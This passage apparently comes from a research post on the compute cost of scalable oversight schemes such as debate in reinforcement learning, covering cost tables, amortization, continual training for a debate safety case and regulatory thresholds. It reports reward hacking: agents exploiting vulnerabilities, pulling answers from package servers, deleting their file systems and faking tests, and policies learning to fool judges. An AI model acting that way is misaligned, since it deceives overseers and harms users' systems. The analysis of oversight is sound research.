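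| Run | Share for reinforcement learning | Extra cost at 1.5 | Extra cost at 2 | Extra cost at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, $3 million | 5% | $75,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| | 50% | $750,000 | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Medium, $10 million | 5% | $250,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| | 50% | $2.5 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| Frontier, $225 million | 5% | $6 million | $11 million | $34 million |
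| | 50% | $56 million | $113 million | $338 million |
| Increase for a run of any size | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 15% |
| | 50% | 25% | 50% | 150% |

If oversight takes up 5% of the training budget, the choice of scheme hardly affects the total, and a developer could pick whichever works best. If it takes up 50%, a scheme that quadruples the cost of oversight raises the total cost of training a model to 2.5 times the original.

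The table applies the scheme to every rollout, which is too pessimistic for most current training. DeepSeek builds each of its agent tasks with a way to verify the result, so those tasks don't need debate. If only a fraction $u$ of the reinforcement learning budget goes to tasks that no program can check, the run's cost rises by $s\,u\,(m-1)$. With $s = 0.5$, $m = 4$ and $u = 0.2$, the run costs 30% more instead of 150%. A developer can therefore afford an expensive scheme by using it only on tasks that no program can check, although $u$ will probably grow as models take on research and other open-ended work.

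Some developers cannot simply buy more compute, because they already use every chip they can get. They have to ask how much learning they would give up. The ScaleRL study fitted performance $R$ against compute $C$ with the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_0$ is the performance at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that achieves half the possible gain and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With $B = 1$, a budget of four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ achieves 80% of the possible gain. If oversight doubles the cost of every step, the same budget achieves 67%, and if it quadruples the cost, 50%. At forty times $C_{\text{mid}}$, the three figures are 98%, 95% and 91%.

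A costly oversight scheme therefore takes little from a long training run but a lot from a short one. For the shorter run, a scheme that doubles the cost has to raise the possible gain by a fifth to break even. An increase that large is plausible if the alternative is a judge that the policy learns to fool, but unlikely if an automatic check would be enough.

### Spreading the cost over later use

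An exchange about *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) raised the question of who pays, and when. The paper compared debate with other ways of helping a weak judge, using nine sets of questions and about five million language model calls. The researchers trained no models and acknowledged that their results were not direct evidence about debate as a training method.

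Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that the paper did not discuss compute, which seemed to be the central issue. An estimate he got from Claude suggested that a debate took 8 to 10 times as much compute as asking the question directly, without accounting for the debaters being larger models. One of the researchers replied that this was the wrong comparison, because debate is meant for training, and the compute used in training is spread over all later use.

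The reply is right about the size of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion in 2025 on inference, the computing that answers users' requests. Running a debate for each request, at 8 to 10 times the cost of answering it directly, would have added $19 billion to $24 billion. The worst case in the table, $338 million, is less than 2% of that added cost and 12.5% of the inference spending.

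But the reply holds only if the model stays in use long enough for the company to earn the money back. In 2026 Anthropic released three versions of its Fable model within six months. If a company paid the extra $338 million for each of four models a year, the total would be half of that inference bill. Successive versions can share some training, which would lower the total if what the policy learned from oversight survives the later training.

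Companies also train models that no customer uses. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newly published charts include three unreleased models, the strongest of which the company already uses internally. Such a model's value to the company's own research has to cover the cost of overseeing it. A developer that gives its weights away, as the Allen Institute does, pays for oversight while everyone else shares the benefit.

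The researcher expected the next project to help the team estimate training costs better. DeepMind did not report how many accelerator-hours its 2026 training experiment used, and that number is still needed to settle the exchange.

### Training that never stops

The argument from later use fails if the model is safe only as long as training continues. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving made a proposal of this kind in 2025, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It rests on four claims:

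1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Continued training supports the third claim. Debate can at best show that the agent is honest on average on questions like those it has trained on, and its work will drift away from those questions. If debates continue during deployment and the agent keeps learning from them, a dishonest habit loses reward soon after it appears. The fourth claim covers mistakes made before then, so the argument does not extend to settings where one error could be a disaster.

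Let $c$ be the cost of an ordinary answer, $X$ the extra cost of training before release, and $N$ the number of answers the model gives in its lifetime. Suppose that the developer debates and trains on a fraction $g$ of the answers, at an extra cost of $h$ ordinary answers each. The average cost per answer is then

$$c + \frac{X}{N} + g\,h\,c.$$

As $N$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the third stays the same. If a debate and the weight update each cost about as much as 10 answers, $h$ is 20. Debating 1% of answers raises the average cost per answer by 20%, and debating 5% doubles it. For a service with an annual inference bill of $2.7 billion, debating 1% of answers adds $540 million a year. That is more than the largest one-off amount in the table, and it rises with use.

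The same scheme seems to need a much smaller share of compute when used inside a company. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its research and development compute in that week of July. If the agents' own work accounted for all of that 12%, debating 1% of the work would add 2.4% to total research and development compute. A developer could reasonably accept that increase for the setting Buhl and colleagues have in mind, and then sell customers a model whose weights stay fixed, but the safety case would not cover the customers' use.

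A small sample has drawbacks too. When the developer debates fewer answers, a new fault can last longer before training corrects it, so the model is suitable only where more errors are acceptable. Each update also changes the model slightly, so somebody has to test it again.

### Cheap to train and useful once trained

Evan Hubinger's 2020 paper *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* separates these two kinds of cost. A method is *training competitive* if a developer can use it to train a model without falling far behind rivals who use another method, and *performance competitive* if the finished model is as useful as theirs. Mowshowitz was counting the cost of running a debate each time somebody asks a question, which affects performance competitiveness. The researcher was defending a method whose costs almost all affect training competitiveness.

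Continued training hurts both, because its cost is added to the price of each answer. Iterated amplification without distillation does worst on performance, since the user pays for a whole tree of answers. By contrast, a policy trained against a cheap judge costs little to train, but it may be worse than a model whose training stopped earlier.

"Falling far behind" is easier to picture as a delay. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. If a developer's budget for each run also quadruples every year, the developer can pay for a more expensive run by waiting. It would wait 13 days to cover a 5% increase in cost, five weeks for 15%, three and a half months for 50% and eight months for 150%.

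Anthropic has accepted a delay at the lower end of that range. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 the company announced it would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and turn to security and alignment research. An eight-month delay would be a much larger sacrifice while rivals kept releasing models every few weeks.

### What could make developers pay

Reward hacking gives developers a commercial reason to spend more on oversight, because customers notice when a coding agent fakes its tests or wrecks their files. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's agents often tried to cheat. They exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, extracted answers from package servers and sometimes removed the file system they were working in. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan warns that intense training amplifies any flaw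 in a reward.

However, the first remedies are cheaper than debate. DeepSeek tightened the restrictions on its sandboxes and counted a crashed environment as a failed attempt. It also credits better data and environments with essentially all of its post-training gains, so an oversight scheme has to compete for money with work that visibly improves the product. Debate and amplification are meant to catch mistakes that customers cannot recognise, which developers have the least commercial reason to fix. A developer concerned only with product quality would probably pay for better judges and a sample of audits, but not for a scheme that doubles the cost of training.

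Competition makes this worse when the benefit of oversight is hard to see, since a rival that skips it can release sooner. A rule that binds every developer would remove that disadvantage, but existing laws in California and New York decide which models to cover partly by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That threshold could discourage oversight. Suppose a model takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations, half of them for reinforcement learning. An oversight scheme that doubles that half brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶. If the law counts the compute used to produce critiques and verdicts, the developer takes on legal duties that a rival training the same model without the scheme would avoid.

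IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. This threshold would cover both versions of that model. OpenAI's chief scientist has instead proposed limits based on pretraining loss, but Kaplan objects that they would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning. The share $s$ would then rise, and the same oversight scheme would take more of the budget.

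Regulators could also ask what share of compute goes to oversight. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor how it allocates compute, along with other measures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A required share would be easier to check than the quality of a judge, but a developer could meet it by using compute on useless judging.

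### Cheaper tokens and longer outputs

Falling token prices will help less than they seem to. If the price of a token drops to a quarter and the average rollout becomes three times as long, a rollout still costs 75% as much as before. Cheaper tokens also leave the multiplier unchanged, because they lower the cost of the solution and the critique by the same proportion.

Some technical changes reduce the computation that oversight needs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes but only 8 billion for most tokens it reads, and judges mostly read. A judge of this design that reads 4,000 tokens and writes 1,000 needs 40% less computation than one that uses 16 billion parameters throughout. Lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter, which reduces the computation needed to add turns to a long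 debate.

DeepSeek also trains the model to follow an effort setting from 1 to 100 by penalizing reasoning tokens less at higher settings. A developer could use the same control to give critics a low setting on easy problems and a high one where the judge is unsure. The compute used for a critique would then depend on how much checking the solution needs rather than on how long the policy has learned to think.
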